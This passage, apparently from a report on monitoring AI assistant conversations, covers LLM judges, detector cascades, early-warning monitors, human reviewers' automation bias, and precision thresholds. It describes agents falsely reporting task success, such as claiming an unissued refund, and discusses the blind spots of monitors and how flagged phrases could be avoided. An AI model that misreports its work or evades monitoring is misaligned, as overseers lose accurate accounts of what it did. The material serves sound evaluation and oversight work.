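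A hundred labels may not be enough for a shop. If 2 percent of its conversations are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain about two bad ones, which is far too few to learn weights from. The shop would have to label thousands of conversations, or add known bad ones and then correct for their inflated share of the sample.

### Signals that share a blind spot

Combining signals helps most when they miss different things. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests on short answers, combinations of scores based on resampling and stated confidence beat the best single score of that kind in 19 of 20 settings. Combinations of six scores based on word probabilities beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20, and the researchers suggest that those scores were too similar. Ren and colleagues found that majority voting made results steadier, though it did not beat the best single judge on real chats.

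Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured what this means for a reviewer with limited time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered questions that required calculations from companies' financial filings and got 30 percent wrong. If reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, these methods of choosing them would catch the following shares of the errors:

| How the answers were chosen | Errors caught |
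|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| The model's own assessment of its answer | 37% |
| That assessment combined with three word-probability scores | 38% |
| A probe on the model's internal activations | 45% |

A perfect ranking would have caught about 66 percent of the wrong answers, since there were more than the reviewers could check. Adding three scores to the model's self-assessment gained only one point. All four scores come from the model's output, and the model repeated most of its errors in all eight resampled answers. The probe used different information and did better on these confident errors. But its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 across the models tested when Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another.

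### From cheap rules to a person

In a cascade, cheap checks run on every conversation, an LLM judge evaluates the ones they flag, and people read the ones the judge passes on. The "any of the five" rule from the example would flag about 1,660 bad conversations and 13,850 sound ones out of 100,000. If a judge then kept 85 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the sound ones, reviewers would receive about 1,410 bad conversations and 1,385 sound ones. Reviewers who read 500 of these a day would find about 250 bad ones, compared with about 54 without the judge. The shop would pay for the judge on only 15.5 percent of its conversations.

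Recall drops from 83 to 71 percent because the judge discards some bad conversations. The gain in precision also depends on the judge discarding conversations that the rules wrongly flagged. If it kept 40 percent of them instead of 10, precision would be about 20 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, similarly notes that passing cases from a fast model to a slower one doesn't help if both make the same mistakes.

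In a different type of cascade, the cheap model decides the easy cases and refers only the uncertain ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with Jev, a fast decision model, backed up by the best LLM judge for each test set. On six test sets, the cascade cost 16 to 48 percent as much as using the judge throughout and was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate. On a seventh, Jev alone was better than the judge, so the cascade cost far less and was 1.2 points more accurate. The first six were sets where an ideal threshold could match the judge at lower cost, so the savings may not apply elsewhere.

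Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan, uses a longer cascade for its customer-service agent, which Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe. An outside model screens finished conversations and gives each a suspicion score. Signs such as low satisfaction, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can raise the score. They can't by themselves put a conversation in the high-confidence group, which requires a visible defect and specific evidence in the record. The system then chooses cases for closer analysis from three places:

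- the highest-scoring cases with strong evidence, to find the most problems quickly;
- cases close to the screening threshold, to learn where the screener is unsure;
- low-scoring or rare cases, to find kinds of failure that the screener doesn't yet recognise.

Jiang and colleagues warn that taking only the top scores would reinforce the screener's existing bias. Reading the last group takes some time, but without it nobody would learn what the screener misses.

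One model call analyses each chosen case, and an independent model reviewer challenges the analysis. The reviewer can find a fault, find that the agent behaved as expected, or leave the case undecided. A confirmed fault must also pass a final check for complete evidence. Cases that the system can't confirm stay inconclusive or go to a person. The share of all conversations with a confirmed fault is therefore a lower bound on the real fault rate, if the confirmations are right. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how these verdicts compare with human labels.

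*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order in which reviewers read conversations should depend on the probability of a fault, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm it could cause and how long the review takes. For example, a shop might reasonably read a conversation with a 10 percent chance of wrong advice about a shelf's maximum load before one with a 40 percent chance of a wrong colour name. On the paper's own benchmark, ranking by risk alone caught almost as much as the fuller ranking on one measure when reviewers could read 20 percent of answers. The fuller ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

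OpenAI uses a strong model near the start of the process instead of rules that take little compute. It reported in March 2026 that its monitor covers 99.9 percent of its internal coding-agent traffic and sends more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. It also said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as other cases.

That agreement doesn't establish the monitor's recall, because employees and the monitor may detect the same conspicuous behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents are conspicuous. Employees report 10 of those, and the monitor flags all 20 plus 10 less obvious ones. The monitor has caught every reported incident but missed 70 of the 100. To estimate recall, OpenAI would need incidents found in a way that doesn't depend on how noticeable they are.

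### Warning before the conversation ends

Flags on finished conversations usually come too late to help the customer. A program that reads a conversation as it unfolds could call in a person sooner, but it has less evidence. A small error rate at each step can also add up to many false alarms, as with contradiction checks on long conversations.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by setting the threshold for whole runs. After each step, the program estimates the probability that the agent will fail within a chosen number of further steps. It learns this from past runs labelled only as successes or failures, and makes no LLM calls while monitoring. To set the threshold, the researchers take the highest estimate from each successful run in a separate set and choose a level that about 90 percent of these estimates fall below. About 10 percent of future successful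 runs should then trigger a warning, provided they resemble the earlier ones.

The table shows average results on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. The last column counts failed runs without a warning as zero.

| Failure predicted within | Failed runs warned about | Successful runs warned about | Average share of a failed run left after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
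| 12 steps | 86.2% | 11.8% | 34.4% |
| Any number of steps | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |

Earlier warnings missed more failures. Average recall ranged from 56.1 to 93.0 percent across the four benchmarks. About a third of the τ²-Bench runs failed, but in a service where only 2 percent of runs fail, about 14 percent of the three-step warnings would be right.

Every task in the test set had also appeared in training, so the program may partly have learned which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues have not measured how it performs on new tasks or new agents.

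A program trained on final outcomes would also learn to treat a run as sound whenever the agent completed the task, even if the run had other problems. When the researchers checked 265 successful shop runs against five written rules, 21 had broken at least one, for example by acting on an order whose status no longer allowed it.

There may be little evidence of a coming failure early in a conversation. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026), three LLM judges read complete failed conversations and agent runs from five datasets and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. They rated only 4.7 to 11.3 percent of turns as highly relevant, and on average the first one came 59 to 84 percent of the way through. In the customer-support data, a 20-turn conversation would have about one such turn, around turn 15. The judges knew how each conversation ended, so they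 may have judged relevance differently from someone reading the conversation as it unfolded. People who rated 50 of the cases found a similar pattern.

Baidya and colleagues also found a combination that clearly helped. One part of their monitor estimates the risk of failure from the whole conversation so far, and tends to react early but inaccurately. The other identifies the few turns that matter most, and reacts later but more accurately. With the same simple stopping rule, adding the second part raised the best accuracy on customer-support conversations from 69.5 to 81.3 percent. With a better stopping rule, accuracy reached 87.4 percent, about the same as the 87.2 percent achieved by a frontier LLM that reread the conversation at every turn.

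On the support data, each decision cost about 2 cents with GPT-5.2 and less than a thousandth of a cent with the small monitor. At ten decisions per conversation, 100,000 conversations would cost about 20,000 dollars with GPT-5.2 and about 7.50 dollars with the monitor, not counting its training. But unlike a general-purpose LLM, the monitor needs past conversations with known outcomes before it can start. A company may also have to retrain parts of it when its assistant changes.

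Early warnings could also save computation. In Li and colleagues' failed runs that triggered a warning, an average of 58.1 percent of the tokens came after the first warning. Stopping every run at its first warning would have saved those tokens, but it would also have stopped 27 of the 98 runs that produced a usable answer. In one of these 27, the code-running tool failed three times, yet the evidence the agents had gathered supported the final answer well. Li and colleagues therefore treat a warning as a reason to change the search or ask for more evidence. They tried this on ten tasks, and eight produced usable answers. Only one of the two failed runs had triggered a warning, so the trial is far too small to show how much computation the approach saves.

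## Why should a flag not be treated as a verdict?

People treat a flag as a verdict when they act on it without reading the conversation. The furniture shop might withhold the assistant's reply, report the conversation to management as a failure, or close the customer's account. In the opening example, 86 percent of such decisions would be wrong because bad conversations are rare. A more precise detector would lower that figure, but flags are also wrong for other reasons.

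### A signal is only near the problem

Agents often end a failed task by reporting success. For example, an airline's assistant may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and describes a detector trained to catch it on simulated customer-service runs. The detector uses the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message to determine whether it resembles messages from earlier false successes. It does not check whether the refund exists.

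The detector works well for choosing which runs to read. When it flagged 10 percent of runs, it found 72 percent of the false successes, while the best LLM judge found 13 percent at the same flag rate. But in half of the runs the detector flagged, the agent had done the job, and that share would be higher in a service with fewer false successes than the test's 7 percent.

Advani also took messages in which agents admitted failure and rewrote them to sound confident. The outcomes hadn't changed, but the answers from the detector and the judges changed in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. The paper describes the detector as "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor" and recommends comparing the agent's claims with the database when the stakes are high.

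### A detector can fail on a different service

The same detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on randomly chosen runs from the service it was trained on, and 0.83 on new tasks. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.67. Training on agents from 2024 and testing on newer ones gave 0.73. A threshold that worked for the airline could therefore flag far too many or too few shop conversations. Labelling 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new service recovered much of the loss for a simpler version of the detector.

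Fixed rules can also flag harmless behavior. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with a scripted agent. A rule that required the tools in a set order caught all 50 runs in which the agent called the wrong tool, and it raised no false alarms on runs in which the agent followed the correct procedure. On an agent that didn't follow the script, the rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that eight other rules had not flagged. Some of those 27 runs may have had real faults, but a different order of steps can also be harmless.

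### A judge may not have the facts

Suppose an agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check. Its reply to the customer is the same as if it had done the check, so a judge given only the request and the reply can't detect the omission.

Mohammadi showed how easily a test can hide this. The study planted 300 faults in correct runs, 200 of which left the reply unchanged. The table shows how often three judges flagged faulty and clean runs:

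| Judge | Faults that left the reply unchanged (200) | Promises invented in the reply (50) | Clean runs (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, request and reply only | 54.5% | 50% | 33% |
| Same model, full trace, told to check each step | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, full trace, told to check each step | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

The reply-only judge seems to find more than half of the faults it can't see. To expose this, Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

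$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty runs} - \text{flag rate on their clean originals}$$

For the reply-only judge, Δ was zero on these faults. It gave the same verdict on both versions in all 151 pairs because the text it read was identical. Its 54.5 percent reflects its tendency to flag certain kinds of request. That tendency changed when the same model and prompt were run on a newer version of the software, with flag rates for these four types of fault falling from 34–76 percent to 20–26 percent.

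With the full trace and instructions to check each step, the larger model did very well on the hidden faults, but it missed most of the invented promises, which were visible in the reply. Both models are small by current standards. A stronger one would probably catch more of the promises, but no model could detect a skipped check from a reply that doesn't reveal it.

Judges can remain inaccurate even with more context. Advani gave judges whole traces and, in one set-up, the task's official requirements, which the agent had not been given. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as accurate, and rated agents that reported failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely reported success. The newest judge in that test was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

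Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested newer judges on research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They planted one failure in each trace or report and asked judges to score the original and the flawed version separately. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The best success rates were 45.7 percent for errors of reasoning, 54.5 percent for errors in using tools and 47.5 percent for faults in the final report. Ties counted against the judge, so these rates can't be compared with a coin toss. Even so, a planted failure often didn't lower the score.

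Judging one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's score on reasoning errors from 37.1 to 55.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1 to 55.4 percent. But reports that drifted off topic were easier to recognise when the judge read the whole report. Later models may do better on both kinds of problem.

### A judge may share the model's blind spots

An LLM judge may overlook the same errors that another language model fails to fix. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with 500 hard questions, mainly on programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four flawed versions of each answer, with a different kind of error in each:

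- it swapped a cause and its effect;
- it left out a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user;
- it replaced one name with another, such as the name of a programming library;
- it reversed a piece of logic, such as "true" and "false".

It also wrote a short complaint, like one a user might send, that explained how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised all 2,000 flawed answers twice, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations, after using a model to filter out complaints that were only a matter of taste.

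Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results in two ways. With the complaint in view, it decided whether each revision had fixed the error. Without being told which error to look for, it then chose the better of the two revisions. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not:

| Errors and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
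|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% of 574 |
| Natural, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Natural, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

Feedback helped both models fix errors, but the judge often preferred the answer that was still wrong. When Gemini 3 Flash revised natural errors, the judge chose the unfixed answer 62.8 percent of the time. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found that a scoring model undervalued rewrites based on users' feedback.

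To look for shared blind spots, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when it had been able to fix that error without help, and 72.2 percent when it had needed the complaint. This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that a model judges badly where it performs badly, since some errors may be hard for any reader to see. The judge also appeared to favor changes to tone and formatting, which made up a larger share of the changes in revisions made without feedback.

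The figures for natural errors, 34 to 54 percent, are weak evidence. A model decided which answers counted as fixed, and people checked a sample. Their agreement with the model was high for planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but low for natural ones (0.24, on 63 cases). Some answers labelled as fixed may therefore still have been wrong, and the judge may have been right to reject them. The 54.6 percent on planted errors is more reliable, but it is still poor for a choice between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one.

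The same judge preferred o3's original answer to the corrupted one in 97 to 99 percent of cases, so it could recognise most of these errors when comparing two otherwise nearly identical texts. A conversation log contains no clean copy for comparison. If a customer complains and the judge finds nothing wrong, a reviewer should still read the conversation.

Asking the same model again in a different way may not correct its mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five judging methods on 931 runs by agents that operate phones, using each method with two underlying models. It then collected the runs that at least four of the five methods got wrong with the same model. A majority vote among the methods would have confirmed the mistake in all of these runs.

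### A convincing explanation can be wrong

LLM judges usually give reasons, which makes their flags look better justified. *RankJudge* tests whether those reasons are right. It uses 652 pairs of long conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. In each pair, one conversation has a mistake planted in one of the assistant's turns. A judge gets credit only if it chooses the better conversation, identifies the turn with the mistake and picks the correct type of mistake from a list of seven.

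The benchmark rates judges and conversation pairs on one scale, much like chess players. If a judge has rating *J* and a pair has rating *P*, the estimated chance of a fully correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(P-J)/400}}$$

For pairs of median difficulty, the published ratings imply these results:

| Judge | Invents an answer that the source lacks | Answers an ambiguous question without asking what it means |
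|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 2% |

Opus 4.7 would be excellent at detecting invented answers but poor at detecting missing questions, though its explanations might sound equally sure in both cases. Weak judges often chose the label "evasion" whatever the actual mistake, and the most extreme one used it 41.6 percentage points too often. Opus 4.7 still performed worse than the older Opus 4.6 after four rewrites of the prompt.

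A company also needs to know which model generated the test conversations, because a judge is likely to get an inflated score when tested on mistakes it planted itself. GPT-5.5, which generated the original conversations, ranked second of the 21 judges. When Opus 4.7 generated a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other judges stayed in nearly the same order. The order of the judges also changed when they scored conversations one at a time, as they would have to when reviewing a log.

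Agreement between judges doesn't show that their reasons are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the scoring instructions for a panel of five judges without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people.

The explanation is sometimes useful even when the verdict isn't. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used simulated customers to study a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic check that could block a release reported no failures. In a larger set of 220, the automated judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of them under brand voice.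 The release check didn't use the scores anyway. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. Reviewers could have used the notes to decide what to read, even though the verdict suggested that the agent had no defects.

### A flag can become a target

If the shop rewards its developers for reducing the number of flags, they could make the assistant more accurate or stop it from using the phrases that the software looks for. Both would reduce the number of flags, and the second may be easier. A low number would then be weaker evidence that the assistant is accurate.

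Any process that selects replies because they pass a check will also select replies that the check wrongly passes, even if nobody is trying to cheat. When Nie and colleagues used their contradiction detector to choose a chatbot's replies, flags almost disappeared, but most of the contradictions that people noticed remained.

### The case for trusting a judge

Human reviewers also disagree with one another, so perfect agreement is an unfair standard for software. On multi-speaker voice conversations, the judge in *MSI-Bench* (2026) agreed with people on 82.6 percent of decisions, while people agreed with one another on 79.3 percent. The annotators had seen the judge's evidence, which may have raised the judge's figure. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, agreement measured by kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. In *Do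 LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), one of the researchers agreed with a judge on the better of two multi-turn replies in 74 of 80 cases. GPT-5's performance on contradictions also shows that a strong judge can be accurate when the task is clear.

How well a judge agrees with people depends heavily on how its task is worded. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving a judge a detailed scoring guide raised its correlation with experts' grades of financial work from 0.204 to 0.627. Trained human graders who used the guide reached 0.965. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how models clarify scientific tasks over several turns, two judges' agreement with people reached kappas of 0.64 and 0.70 on one measure but only 0.47 on another. Some questions may be too vague for even people to answer consistently. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026),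 pairs of people rated the naturalness, fluency and coherence of 12 French medical training dialogues, and their agreement was close to zero.

Claims that AI judges outperform people can rest on an unfair comparison. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one label and measure how closely the judge matches it. That label is steadier than any one person's rating, so comparing the judge's score with the agreement between individual people favours the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three studies of judges that rate code and the notes programmers write about it, and instead compared each person with the combined rating of the others. By this measure, the best judges from the original studies scored below people overall, and using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results.

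An AI judge seemed better than human raters on the code summaries those raters disagreed about most. But when He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person, that person also seemed better. Selecting items because certain raters disagree about them makes those raters look worse than anyone they are compared with.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator on a particular task. Their software repeatedly draws a sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. If *R*<sub>h</sub> is the agreement among people and *R*<sub>m</sub> the agreement with the model included, the model passes on a panel of the standard size when the data show with enough confidence that

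$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

If people's agreement is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's must be above 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35 percent of the tested combinations with a standard prompt and in 47 percent with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The test is meaningful only if people agree reasonably well with each other, and Omar and colleagues suggest a minimum agreement of 0.2. A pass means the model is about as good as a typical annotator on average, so it can still be wrong about a particular customer.

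### When can software decide alone?

Some checks do settle the matter. Software can establish that a file exists, that the lines of an invoice add up or that a credit is larger than 25 dollars, and a person would add nothing by looking again. It can reasonably act alone when these conditions hold:

- **The question is about a fact.** "Is the credit above the cap?" qualifies, while "Was that medical advice?" does not.
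- **The software reads the fact itself.** It has to query the payment record, because the agent's statement that it issued a refund may be false.
- **The record is complete.** A missing approval proves nothing if managers also approve credits by phone.
- **Somebody has measured the false alarms.** The measurement should use recent conversations from the same service, and enough of them. Zero false alarms in 100 clean runs, as in Mohammadi's test, still allows a rate of up to 3.6 percent. If 5 percent of runs were faulty, precision could then be as low as 55 percent.
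- **A mistake is cheap and easy to reverse.** The customer should also have a way to reach a person.

The cap on credits can meet all of these if the software stops the payment and asks a member of staff to approve it.

A check can be correct about what it tests and still flag a good result. For example, a program may correctly report that a folder contains no file called "invoice.pdf" when the agent has saved a good invoice under another name. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates real failures from good results that the checker rejected and from tasks that were impossible. Two LLM annotators sorted 150 runs this way and disagreed about the verdict or the category on 74, so people had to review those.

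High stakes can rule out automation even when an LLM judge agrees well with people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says replacing human ratings may be appropriate when the quality being measured is well defined and errors have limited consequences, but it keeps expert judgement as the standard for safety and mental health.

### What a wrong flag costs

How precise a flag needs to be depends on what happens next. Let *G* be the gain from acting on a correct flag, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *p* the precision. Acting on flags pays off on average when

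$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Some invented amounts for the shop show how far the requirement can move:

| Action | Gain if the flag is right | Loss if it is wrong | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the conversation in the review queue | $50 | $5 | 9% |
| Withhold the answer | $30 | $10 | 25% |
| Close the customer's account | $25 | $500 | 95% |

The detector from the opening example has 14 percent precision, which is good enough for the review queue but not for any other use in the table. A wrong flag in the queue takes five minutes of a reviewer's time. If the shop withholds an answer because of a wrong flag, the customer goes without correct information, although the shop can limit the damage by offering help from a person instead.

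Wrongly closing an account harms an innocent customer, and much of that harm won't appear in the shop's own figures, so the requirement should be higher than 95 percent. The risk also grows with use. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent and independent errors, a customer who has fifty unproblematic conversations faces a 40 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. But the errors aren't independent. A customer whose ordinary way of writing triggers the software will be flagged repeatedly, and a rule that closes accounts after three flags would close that customer's account even though the flags were wrong.

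## How should flagged conversations be reviewed and counted?

The furniture shop's detector raises 11,400 flags a day, but its five reviewers can read only 500 conversations. The shop has to choose which flags they open and work out what their findings imply about the conversations nobody reads.

### Choosing a threshold

If the detector scores each conversation, the shop can sort the flags by score and read the top 500. This keeps the daily workload fixed, but when more conversations score high, the cut-off rises and reviewers skip conversations they would have read the day before. A fixed threshold avoids this, but it may flag more conversations than the staff can read. The shop can combine the two by recording how many conversations pass a fixed threshold and reading as many of them as it has time for.

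Flags for serious problems need a lower threshold for review. By the calculation in the previous section, a review that costs $5 and gains $50 when the flag is right pays off at a precision of 9 percent. If a correct flag prevents a $2,000 accident, such as a shelf that falls because the assistant gave the wrong load limit, a precision of 0.25 percent is enough. One threshold can't suit both cases, so safety flags should have their own queue.

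The detector with the best average score may miss more of the serious cases. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average F1 across the four categories of patient message, 0.475 compared with 0.404 for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini rated 62 of the 63 urgent or emergency messages as at least urgent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only 55. A clinic that most wants to avoid missing an urgent patient might prefer GPT-4o mini and accept more false alarms.

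The same study tested a rule that accepts a label when two models agree and sends the message to a person when they don't. The models disagreed on 32 to 43 percent of messages. These messages tend to be ambiguous, and reviewers may judge them more slowly and less reliably than ordinary ones. Even when two models agreed that a message needed urgent review by a clinician, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

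### Two quotations for every flag

Reviewers can check a flag more quickly when it comes with evidence. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the step where an agent's failed run went wrong. For each suspected error, the system has to quote two passages word for word: the agent's mistaken statement or action, and the instruction, earlier result or other text that it conflicts with. The system discards any suspected error that lacks either quote. For the shop's excessive credit, the two quotes would be the call that issued 60 dollars and the rule that caps credits at 25.

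Ordinary software can check that both quotations occur in the record. This matters because LLM-based detectors sometimes report content that clearly isn't there, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organisations.

A diagnosis can be wrong even when the quotations supporting it are real. Qi and colleagues' system found the decisive step in 52.8 percent of failed customer-service runs and 24.4 percent of failed programming runs, which were much longer. Without the stage that collects quotations, those figures fell to 46.3 and 20.9 percent.

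A flag should also show what happened after the error. In 50 failed runs from other benchmarks, annotators found 331 errors besides the decisive ones, and the agents later repaired 205 of them. A reviewer who saw only the two quotations might report a mistake that the agent later corrected. The rule also discards errors with nothing to quote, including many silent tool errors.

### What a visible verdict does to the reviewer

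People often adopt a machine's verdict even when it's wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

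The effect seems smaller when people commit to an answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 percent, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent) and corrected a mistake in 29, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9 percent. These tasks differ too much from reading mammograms to show how much of the gap comes from judging first.

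The effort needed to reject a flag also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work. A review screen where "confirm" takes one click and "reject" requires a written reason would therefore make reviewers more likely to confirm flags.

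*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the positive results came from online workers with little reason to check carefully. Trained reviewers may be better than those workers at rejecting wrong flags, but Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and they still showed the bias.

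Showing reviewers the verdict can also bias measurements. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with a language model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people often adopted them and felt more confident. The model then scored higher when it was graded against those labels. Visible verdicts could inflate the shop's estimate of precision in the same way. If reviewers confirmed every correct flag and also one wrong flag in ten, measured precision would be 23 percent instead of 14.

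### Hiding the flag

The shop could hide the detector's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. But telling reviewers that software has looked at a case and withheld its opinion can itself affect them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who decided on treatments for patients with severe breathing problems. The table covers decisions for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong:

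| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the AI deferred to the clinician | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The notice prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, but that comparison was exploratory.

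A reviewer who knows that a conversation has no flag may similarly assume that it's fine. To avoid this, the shop can shuffle flagged and unflagged conversations together and hide all marks until the reviewer has saved a verdict. Reviewing takes longer when the suspicious passage isn't marked, so this method suits conversations that the shop reads for measurement. When the goal is to find and fix problems quickly, showing the evidence at once is probably worth the risk.

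### Rare problems are easy to miss

Reviewers who see few bad cases start to overlook them. Researchers have found this in baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied it with images of white blood cells. When only 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1 percent of those cells on average.

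Asking more people didn't help. A majority vote among seven students missed even more than a single student did. If each of three people independently notices a bad case with probability *p*, the majority notices it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Three reviewers who each catch 40 percent of bad conversations would catch 35 percent by majority vote. If one reviewer's suspicion were enough, they would catch 78 percent, with more false alarms.

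Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Twenty percent of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had labeled those correctly. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms.

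The researchers also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no, and corrected the answers with

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where *p* is the original probability, *f*(*p*) is the corrected one, and the images with known answers determine α and β. With the lower share of cancerous feedback images, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. Groups whose probabilities the researchers corrected missed about 9 percent, with about 3 percent false alarms. The important step was correcting the group's average. Correcting each person's answers alone raised individual misses to around 60 percent.

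Reviewing conversations differs from reviewing blood cells, but the rate of problems among unflagged conversations is much lower than 10 percent. In the opening example, 400 of 88,600 are bad, or about one in 220. A reviewer could read for two days without seeing one. Mixing in flagged conversations and some known bad ones makes problems less rare, and the team can also measure how often the reviewer misses the known ones.

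### Second readers and disagreements

One careful reader is enough for a question like "Was the credit above 25 dollars?" For a question that requires judgement, such as "Was that medical advice?", Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers, who shouldn't know what the detector reported or what result the researchers expect. The second reader also shouldn't see the first reader's verdict.

Three reviewers usually reach a majority, even on hard cases. Qi and colleagues had three annotators look for the decisive error in each failed run, and at least two of them agreed in 98.2 percent of customer-service runs and 91.9 percent of programming runs. When there is no majority, the review team can calculate its problem rate twice, counting the disputed conversations once as bad and once as sound.

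Each reader should save their labels before discussing them with the others. In the patient-message study, two researchers labelled 50 trial messages, compared their decisions and revised their guidelines over six rounds. They later settled disagreements on the test messages by discussion, but didn't keep their original labels in a usable form, so they couldn't report how often they had agreed.

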